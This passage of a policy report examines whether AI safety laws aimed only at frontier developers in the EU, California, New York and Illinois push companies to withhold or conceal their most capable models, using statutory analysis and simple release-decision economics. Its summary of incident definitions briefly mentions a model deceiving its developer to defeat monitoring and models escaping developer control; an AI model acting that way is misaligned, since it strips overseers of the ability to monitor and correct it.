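# Do rules aimed only at frontier AI developers encourage capability hoarding?

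## What frontier-specific rules are and what counts as capability hoarding

Frontier-specific rules are laws and proposed laws that place safety duties only on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The European Union, California and New York all have such laws, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares their texts. Typical duties are to write a safety plan, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Companies subject to these rules are called covered developers, and their smaller rivals have few or no duties under the same rules. Capability hoarding means keeping advanced AI capabilities from others while holding or using them oneself. The rules may give covered developers a reason to hoard their best systems, because the duties cost money and require companies to disclose part of their work.

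### From training to release

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as a large collection of internet text, and that people can adapt to many tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the early case for special rules for the most capable of these models. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Because of the word "could", a model can meet this definition before anyone has demonstrated that it is dangerous.

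Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops held in 2023, point out that "frontier" also has a more everyday sense, meaning whatever is at or beyond the current cutting edge. A group of models defined that way stays small because older ones drop out as the field advances, whereas a group defined by a fixed level of risk keeps growing.

Most laws identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the higher threshold. A fixed threshold behaves like a fixed level of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

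Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. They can then start using the model inside the company, sometimes before testing is complete. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, in which the system performs real tasks and produces value only for the organisation that built it. Employees often use versions without the refusals trained into the public version, and may connect them to private code or let them start new training runs. Anthropic's Claude models have led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

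Release means offering the model to outsiders, and developers can choose how much access to give. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access, where customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers. Open-weight release gives the most access, since anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it.

The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use, often expressed in months. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by 5 December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model. Some gap is unavoidable, if only because testing takes time.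 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies developing them.

### Why single out a few developers

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Performance on some tasks, such as unscrambling words, stayed poor in smaller language models and improved abruptly in larger ones, although researchers dispute how to interpret that pattern. Second, safeguards on a released model are unreliable because users keep finding ways round them. Third, capabilities spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, with licensing as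 a further option for the most dangerous activities.

Cost is part of the argument for exempting everyone else. Training compute is expensive, so a developer that can afford 10^26 FLOP can probably afford to comply with the rules. Toner and Fist applied the same point to competition, noting that the largest models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at models that expensive automatically exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few systems. These arguments assume that capability depends on scale. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this assumption is weakening. It says years of ever larger pretraining runs made the field unusually transparent and centralised, which suited regulators.

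Early advocates disagreed about how such rules would affect secrecy. According to the 2025 proposal for a rising threshold, regulation would discourage secret training runs, particularly if governments made access to advanced chips conditional on oversight. Anderljung and colleagues were more worried, and listed centralisation of power, capture of the regulator by industry and the flight of companies to laxer jurisdictions among the possible side effects of licensing. They also proposed that a developer who cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence should not deploy the model, and should protect it from theft or consider deleting it. Some withholding is therefore intended, and calling a decision "hoarding", as defined above, does not imply that it was a bad one.

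### Where the line runs and when the duties begin

Legislators can define the frontier by model, by company or by tested capability. Training compute is the usual measure for a model because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. An early example of this weakness was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

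Other properties of a model can mislead in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports the figures Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave in response. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on a general index of capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

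Compute can also be counted in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that a developer has to repeat. The answer can put the same model above or below the threshold, and a company has an incentive to prefer the one that leaves it just below.

They would rather regulate the company. An entity-based rule covers a firm because of its size, spending or activity, regardless of the properties of any one model. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a firm would still be covered if it trimmed a single training run. It might divide its spending among several companies, but courts already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and the attempt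 would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies a different drawback, which is that a test based on the whole business may cover a large company in another industry that is only trying AI out.

Tested capability is much closer to the danger than other criteria are, but test results arrive only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes a compromise in which compute serves as a first filter and evaluations then determine what safeguards a model needs.

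When a duty begins may matter more for hoarding than the measure. A release-triggered duty begins when a developer offers a model to outsiders. A development-triggered duty begins when the developer trains the model or uses it internally, even if it never sells the model. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that licences for deployment alone would suffice, because thieves can steal a model and staff can use it before release, and a developer may never intend to release it. They cited American rules on experimental aircraft and on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens as precedents for earlier control.

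A developer's incentives depend on whether the compliance duty begins at release or at training. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model would earn its developer $15 million more than using it only internally, and that compliance costs $20 million. If the duty begins at release, the developer is $5 million better off keeping the model in-house. If the duty begins at training, the developer owes the $20 million either way, so releasing the model still earns it $15 million more. Under that rule, however, the developer may be tempted to hide the model, or to train one just small enough to escape the rule.

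Kwon and Casper similarly conclude that companies may keep their most capable systems internal where oversight concentrates on release. They infer this from the wording of the laws and the commercial value of internal use, and did not observe a company making that choice.

### Withholding, concealment, concentration

Capability hoarding covers several kinds of conduct, and a rule could encourage one while discouraging another.

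Withholding means not releasing a finished model, or releasing it only to chosen partners, while the developer can still use it. For example, a company is withholding if it finishes a model in March, gives it to its own engineers and two banks, and keeps selling the public last year's version. A company that lets anyone use its model through a website but doesn't publish the weights is not withholding in this sense.

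Concealment means keeping a model's existence, abilities or use from regulators or the public. For example, a company might tell the regulator that a new model is a research experiment when its programmers rely on it every day. A developer can withhold a model without concealing it, by announcing the model and openly declining to sell it. A company can also conceal an alarming test result about a model it sells.

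Concentration is a condition of the whole industry in which fewer organisations hold frontier capability. For example, if five companies train frontier models, two might stop when compliance costs rise and rent access from the other three instead. Nobody has hidden anything, and the public may have as good a choice of models as before. Calling this "hoarding" stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but fewer companies now control the technology.

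Threshold avoidance is a different response to the same rules, in which a developer changes a model, a measurement or its corporate structure to stay below the line where duties begin. For example, a developer might cut a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 0.9 × 10^26 and sell the resulting model to everybody. The public gets the model, but the regulator loses the information that the rule would have produced. Toner and Fist compare this with American bank reporting, where some customers split large sums into smaller ones because financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. The categories overlap when a developer falsifies its compute figures, because it is then also concealing something.

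### What would have happened otherwise

A long delay before release is weak evidence about the effect of regulation, because developers also hold models back to finish their own safety tests or to guard against theft. They also have strong commercial reasons to release, which was the argument for public deployment that researchers raised most often in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Judging a rule's effect requires knowing whether a developer would have behaved differently without it, or under a rule that covered every developer.

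A frontier-only rule can be compared with no rule or with a rule for all developers, and the results can differ. Suppose a covered developer releases a model six months after finishing it, and would have spent four months on its own tests if there were no rule. The rule then accounts for two months of the delay. If a rule for all developers would also have led to a six-month delay, those two months come from the duty itself, not from applying it only to frontier developers.

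The universal rule might also be worse because small firms would have to bear its costs, and some would leave the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan say one advantage of a high threshold is that it reduces regulatory pressure towards concentration. So a frontier-specific rule could increase withholding compared with no rule, and still leave capability in more hands than a universal rule would.

No single kind of evidence provides both comparisons. The text of a law shows when duties begin, and therefore what a developer could do to avoid them, but not whether any developer has acted for that reason. Economic models predict what a profit-seeking company would do under stated assumptions, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experts can identify motives that the models omit, but their forecasts are not observations of what companies do.

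The record of 2025 and 2026 includes companies' decisions, with dates and stated reasons. But companies choose which reasons to state, and there are too few frontier developers to form a good comparison group outside the rules. This makes it hard to tell whether a company is limiting compute to stay below a regulatory threshold. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Threshold avoidance could explain this, but McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, which it thinks may affect it more than most of its competitors. That recommendation makes avoidance seem less likely, although the account is the company's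 own.

In other industries with thousands of firms on either side of a legal threshold, researchers can check whether suspiciously many stop just short of it. This is probably about as close as anyone will get to measuring avoidance directly, but it is harder to know whether a handful of AI companies would behave like those firms. In case histories of older technologies, researchers can also use documents to trace a single decision, sometimes decades later, and establish whether the people who chose secrecy mentioned the rule.

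## What current laws require, and whether they reach unreleased models

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois place special duties on frontier developers. Under each law, some duties begin with training or internal use and others begin at release. The incentive to withhold a model depends on how much of the burden begins at release.

Only the European and Californian duties apply as of December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that withheld a model in 2026 may have been preparing for those two laws, but they did not yet apply to it.

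### Coverage, start dates and penalties

The AI Act is a broad product-safety law with a chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how the companies that sign it will comply.

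California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, and lists several questions California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety plans must be.

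New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

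In all three states, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Start | Duties that apply without release | Duties that begin at release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
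| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Disputed for models used only internally | Full duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Public transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
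| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Public transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

The penalties differ by orders of magnitude. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and a much smaller share for the biggest. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under European law. If fear of fines affects a decision about release, European law is more likely to be the reason.

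Smaller frontier developers face little risk of penalties under state law. They must report serious incidents and publish a short transparency report when they release a model, but the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers.

### What withholding avoids under the state laws

The RAISE Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer that deploys a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.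 The Act lists ways this could happen, including the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A developer that never deploys the model does not have to publish this report. This saves little work, because the report can form part of a system card, the document that most leading companies already publish with a new model. Avoiding publicity may matter more, because competitors, journalists and lawyers can read published test results, although the developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

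A company that sells an unreleased model only to chosen partners, such as two banks, has still deployed it under the act and must produce the report. The act makes an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends the exception to research. A company that wanted to share a model privately would therefore have some reason to describe the arrangement as research.

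Most of the other duties apply to a large developer whether or not it releases the model. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and internal use, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so its published promises about internal models have some legal force. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

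New York also requires a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not even develop a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity, main owners and contacts, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Kwon and Casper note that California has no equivalent, so officials there must work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

On paper, then, the state laws give a developer only a weak reason to withhold models, but more room to say little about the ones it withholds. Every three months, a developer must summarise "any assessment" of internal use, but its own framework largely determines how many assessments there are, so a developer that planned few would have few summaries to send.

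The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In New York and Illinois, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best unreleased model and nobody was hurt, this clause would not require the developer to tell the state. The category most likely to cover a purely internal event is a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, but the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

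Both laws exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from freedom of information requests. This protects trade secrets and makes it less risky for companies to be candid with officials, but it also means a company can comply fully without the public knowing how capable its internal models are.

Withholding a model could also let a developer avoid New York's RAISE Act altogether, because the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model on sale to the general public will almost certainly operate there, but one used only by engineers in San Francisco may not. California's similar duties would still apply to that model.

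Illinois goes furthest on verification. It is the first American state to require annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Because audits are due every year whether or not the developer releases a model, it can't avoid them by withholding one. However, the auditor has to check only whether the developer met its obligations and followed its framework, and doesn't have to test the models.

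Illinois also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. California has similar protections, but Kwon and Casper found none in the New York act. A company that fails to register in Illinois owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. That would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue, which may worry more about an employee reporting it.

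### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

No provision of the AI Act expressly addresses internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) examines the articles that might cover it and concludes that whether they do is still an open question.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A system is one or more models combined with the software, tools and permissions needed to act. Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places a system on the European market or puts it into service there, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, it leaves out a company that trains such a model and keeps it for its own staff.

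Pistillo's preferred answer combines two other passages. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A model needs access to code, computers and other tools to do much useful work inside a company, so nearly any serious internal use would involve a system, and the Act would cover both the system and the model.

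The Act's purpose also supports reading it to cover general-purpose models used in-house. If it excluded them, it would still apply to internal systems built on narrower models. It would then treat the less capable technology more strictly, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

But Pistillo also notes, in a footnote, that Recital 97 says the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. This could matter a good deal for hoarding, depending on how the developer uses the model. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next commercial model would struggle to argue that the work is not essential to its products. One that used the model to trade on financial markets with its own money would have a better case. This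 argument against coverage and the main argument for it both rely on recitals, which can help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so both are slightly uncertain.

Article 2(6), one of two research exemptions that might also help a developer avoid the Act, excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. AI companies increasingly use models to do AI research, so a broad reading would exempt one of the most important internal uses. Pistillo rejects that reading because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once a system is in service.

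Pistillo bases the boundary on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers could study it, but not a system that makes the company's training runs more efficient. Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits, because scientific research can be enormous in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a purely scientific discovery about AI may end up in next year's product.

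Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It is unclear which activities this includes. It may also be hard to tell when the exemption ends, because staff can begin by trying out a model and gradually come to depend on it. A developer that wanted to prolong the exemption could keep describing the model as under test.

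The Act also has territorial limits. It can cover an internal system if the system is used in the Union, its user is based there, or its output is used there. The last condition is broad enough that the Act could apply to a research system an American company runs in the United States if the company's European staff use the results. But if the company kept both the model and its output away from its European offices, and sold nothing based on the model in Europe, it would have a strong argument that the Act did not apply to that model.

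Kwon and Casper, who cite an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, are more confident that the Act covers most internal use. They also say that regulators would rarely receive a detailed Model Report on an internal model, because the Code of Practice requires one only when a company places a model on the market. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should have to file a Model Report. Otherwise, the main legal basis for applying the Act to internal use no longer holds.

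This matters because Model Reports contain what a regulator would most want to know about a withheld model. Signatories must describe how they have used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories would have to test a covered internal model for the same ability that makes it valuable in-house.

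Withholding a model could therefore avoid nearly all of the Act's duties for that model, or almost none, depending on how the courts and the Commission interpret a few phrases. A developer that still plans to sell the model in Europe avoids less by postponing its release, because providers of models the Act covers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. The Code also allows signatories to continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

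### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. They call the first scope ambiguity, and the doubts about European research exemptions are one example. The state laws have a smaller version of the same problem. A large developer's framework must provide for a risk review before the company uses a model "extensively" internally, but legislators did not define "extensively." It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company relies on the results.

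The second gap is that the laws rely on assessments at particular moments, while an internal model can change every week. A company has to release distinct versions because customers want a stable product, but its own engineers don't need that stability. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything new if it judges each change to be minor.

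The European Code tries to deal with this by linking reassessment to events such as an increase in computing power or access to new tools. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds. This tracks a changing model more closely than a quarterly report, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

The third gap is a lack of information, which bears most directly on concealment. Once a model is on sale, users, researchers and competitors can notice what it does. For an internal model, a regulator must rely on the developer or a whistleblower. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments, but officials do not automatically receive the underlying test data.

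In a comparison published in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in California or New York for independently checking a company's account. The Illinois law has since made part of their comparison outdated. From 2028, the law will let an auditor see the unredacted documents. That will help expose a false summary, but it will be less useful if the framework was vague from the start.

### Federal measures

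The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, shows how a law can create a much stronger incentive to withhold systems. As Kwon and Casper explain, it would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that kept the system to itself.

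The department would also have to know about a system before it could request anything. A company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the duty to participate, and the department might learn of the breach only from a whistleblower or when the model was eventually released. The bill's demands are intrusive, but its sanction applies only to release. The state laws require much less, but a developer can be fined under them whether or not it sells the model.

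President Trump also issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and a voluntary White House accord followed in September, with deadlines in December. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so. A company that breaks the voluntary accord may suffer politically or lose the government's goodwill, but it cannot be fined under the accord itself. Neither measure replaces a statute that covers internal use.

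### Designs that would cover unreleased models

The simplest remedy is to apply the same duties to a model whether the company sells it or uses it internally. Kwon and Casper favour this principle where a company already meets safety requirements for comparable public systems. A regulator could decide when internal use has begun by looking at what the model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This test tracks the risk well but depends on the company's own description of what the model does.

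Alternatively, the duties could begin once a model had used a set amount of computing power in operation. Officials could check this threshold more easily, but it would sometimes cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also mention penalties that would bar a company from releasing models until it complied with the rules on internal use. These would work on a company that wanted to sell its next model but have little effect on one that was content to keep it in-house.

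Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based rule would make the boundary between models less important. A company above the spending threshold might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had used. Between regular reports, it might also have to disclose important decisions. The company could not avoid reporting on a model by calling it an experiment or by changing it through a series of small updates.

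The approach would also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method, or its most capable agent being able to work with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data. If a rule only required each model to be checked separately, both models might pass even though the combination was dangerous.

The three state laws already go some way in this direction. They cover a developer once it trains one sufficiently large model, but its framework must then address company-wide matters such as security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this type of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The laws still rely on a compute threshold, so a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is exempt from all three, however much it spends. The New York and Illinois laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning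 towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid them by splitting one training run into stages.

The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that dangerous capabilities may spread. A law that applied only to the biggest spenders would not cover a cheap model two years behind the frontier, even if that model could help someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the leading companies would still create risks of their own and need special oversight, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the market.

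This reporting duty would also give companies some incentive not to look, because they can report only what they have found. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise capability-based laws for creating a stronger form of the same incentive. Requiring companies to list their tests would help, because a regulator could at least see what they had not tested.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation aimed more directly at internal use. It would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies and make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators on site could see which models the staff use every day, which a written summary may obscure, and would be better placed to notice when an experiment had become routine.

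The waiting period would change the incentives differently, by making the company forgo faster research for a time whether or not it released the model. Faster research is one of the main benefits of keeping a strong model in-house. The effect would depend largely on how legislators defined "much stronger", since a developer might divide one large advance into several smaller ones, each just below the level that triggers the wait.

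## What economic models predict about the decision to release

A developer weighs any legal reason to withhold an AI model against the other gains and losses from releasing it, so its decision depends partly on how strong that legal reason is. Economists analyse such choices by specifying what each party wants and can do, then working out each party's best option. Their results can show how a rule might lead to withholding, but not how often it does.

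### A simple release calculation

In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished an AI model that will stay useful for T months before something better replaces it. Releasing the model would earn r a month from customers, but imitation by rivals would cost the developer l a month. Release would also use computing power worth s a month to the developer's own staff. The monthly gain from release is r − l − s.

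A release-triggered rule then costs F to comply with and delays release by d months, during which the staff can still use the model. Releasing beats keeping the model in-house if:

(r − l − s)(T − d) > F

Suppose a developer can sell a new AI model for six months (T), and a rule delays release by one month (d) and adds a compliance cost of $50 million (F). A large developer that nets $300 million a month from release would gain $1,800 million without the rule. With the rule, it would sell for five months and pay the compliance cost, leaving $1,450 million, so it still releases. A small developer that nets $9 million a month would gain $54 million without the rule. With the rule, it would lose $5 million by releasing, so it withholds the model.

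A developer breaks even at a monthly gain of $10 million, the $50 million compliance cost divided by the five remaining months. The rule therefore changes the decision only for developers whose monthly gain is between zero and $10 million. The large developer loses $350 million to the rule, $300 million of it from the delay. The small one loses $59 million, $50 million of it from compliance. A regulator worried about large developers should probably care more about how long approval takes than about how much paperwork it involves.

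Delay also matters more when AI models go out of date quickly. If this model were useful for only two months, the developer would have one month to recover the $50 million, so the break-even point would rise to $50 million a month.

A frontier-specific rule would normally exempt the small developer, which would then release and earn its $54 million. Under a universal rule it would withhold, so in this case singling out large developers reduces withholding. But an exempt rival could use the month's delay to win customers from the large developer. If losing them cost the large developer $40 million a month, its gain from release would fall from $1,450 million to $1,250 million. A universal rule would avoid that loss by delaying both companies. The large developer releases under either rule, so the unequal treatment costs it money without changing its decision.

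A large company can also gain little from releasing a model. Suppose a developer could sell access to its model for $400 million a month, but would lose $100 million to imitation and use computing power that is worth $291 million to its own researchers. Release would net it only $9 million. Its revenue is far too high for a revenue-based exemption, so the rule would lead it to withhold the model.

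This case is probably the most relevant to hoarding, because s rises as AI models do more of a developer's research. But the rule changes the developer's decision only if computing power is worth between $290 million and $300 million a month to its staff. Below that range, the developer releases despite the rule, and above it, the developer withholds even without the rule. Rising internal value could therefore lead to a lot of withholding, with regulation responsible for only a small part of it.

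The invented figure of $50 million is also probably too high for the American state laws, under which releasing a model requires little more than a transparency report. Compliance costs measured in other industries are a better guide.

### How the starting point of the duty changes the result

The large developer in the example never decides to hoard anything, but its customers still get the AI model a month after its staff do. The delay, d, is enough to widen the internal-public gap, though it excludes time the developer would have spent on its own tests anyway.

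For each rule, the table shows how much the developer gains by releasing the model instead of keeping it in-house under that same rule.

| Rule | Large developer | Small developer | Addition to the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,800 million | $54 million | None |
| Cost and delay both apply at release | $1,450 million | −$5 million | One month for the large developer; the small one never releases |
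| Cost applies at training, delay at release | $1,500 million | $45 million | One month |
| Cost and delay both apply before any use | $1,500 million | $45 million | None |

If compliance costs begin at training, the small developer bears them whether or not it releases the model, so it again chooses to release. But it may now decide not to train the model. Suppose training costs $20 million and in-house use is worth nothing to the developer. Without a rule, the project makes a profit of $34 million. With a development-triggered duty, it loses $25 million, so the developer would be better off abandoning the project or training a model just below the threshold. If it abandoned the project, the industry would become more concentrated.

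If the delay also covers internal use, staff and customers wait together, so the gap does not grow. But the developer loses a month of in-house work, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has more reason to pass off everyday use as testing.

### Reasons to withhold that need no rule

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named much the same drawbacks of release as those in the calculation, including imitation and scarce computing power. One researcher expected companies to train a large base model, keep it private, and sell cheaper, smaller models trained on its outputs, a method called distillation. Rivals can also distill the large model if they can buy access to it.

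*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a contest between a leading developer and an entrant that distils the leader's model. Distillation can benefit users because it puts better models on the market. The leader can also respond by distilling its own model, which under some conditions drives the entrant out. Imitation therefore gives a developer a reason to keep its largest model private, but the public may still get a weaker version of it, a possibility left out when the decision is treated as a simple choice between releasing and withholding.

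A developer could also sell only to chosen partners. Suppose the developer with $400 million in potential monthly sales could earn $120 million from partners, lose $10 million to imitation and give up computing power worth $40 million. It would net $70 million a month, compared with $9 million from public release, so it would choose the partners with or without the rule. New York's release duties would not change that choice, because they also cover most partner access.

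Security can also justify restricted access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI model that can both repair and attack software. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides receive a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still finishes first. In the paper's calculations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defenders' welfare.

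The developer can instead give defenders the new model weeks before everyone else. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone worked less well because defenders didn't have it either.

Restricting access for 24 weeks was thus the best policy even with no regulation in the calculation. That figure is fragile, however. Landolt and colleagues assumed a developer that cares about defenders' welfare, and they picked a cost of delay from the range in which the best choice was not obvious. Their estimates of each AI model's capabilities came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. When they varied those estimates, a head start for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, but its length varied a good deal.

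### Rules for developers and for the companies they supply

Frontier-specific rules apply to the company that builds a general-purpose model, but not to the hospitals, banks or software firms that adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of these parties a safety rule should cover. It considers a general-purpose developer, G, and a specialist, D, that adapts G's model to one use.

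In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and customers pay for it. G brings the technology to safety level β₀. D can then raise it to β₁, and the two share revenue of r times β₁. G's share is δ. Each side's cost is the square of its own contribution, multiplied by a cost coefficient (c₀ for G and c₁ for D), so every further improvement costs more than the last. Their payoffs are:

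- G: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- D: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

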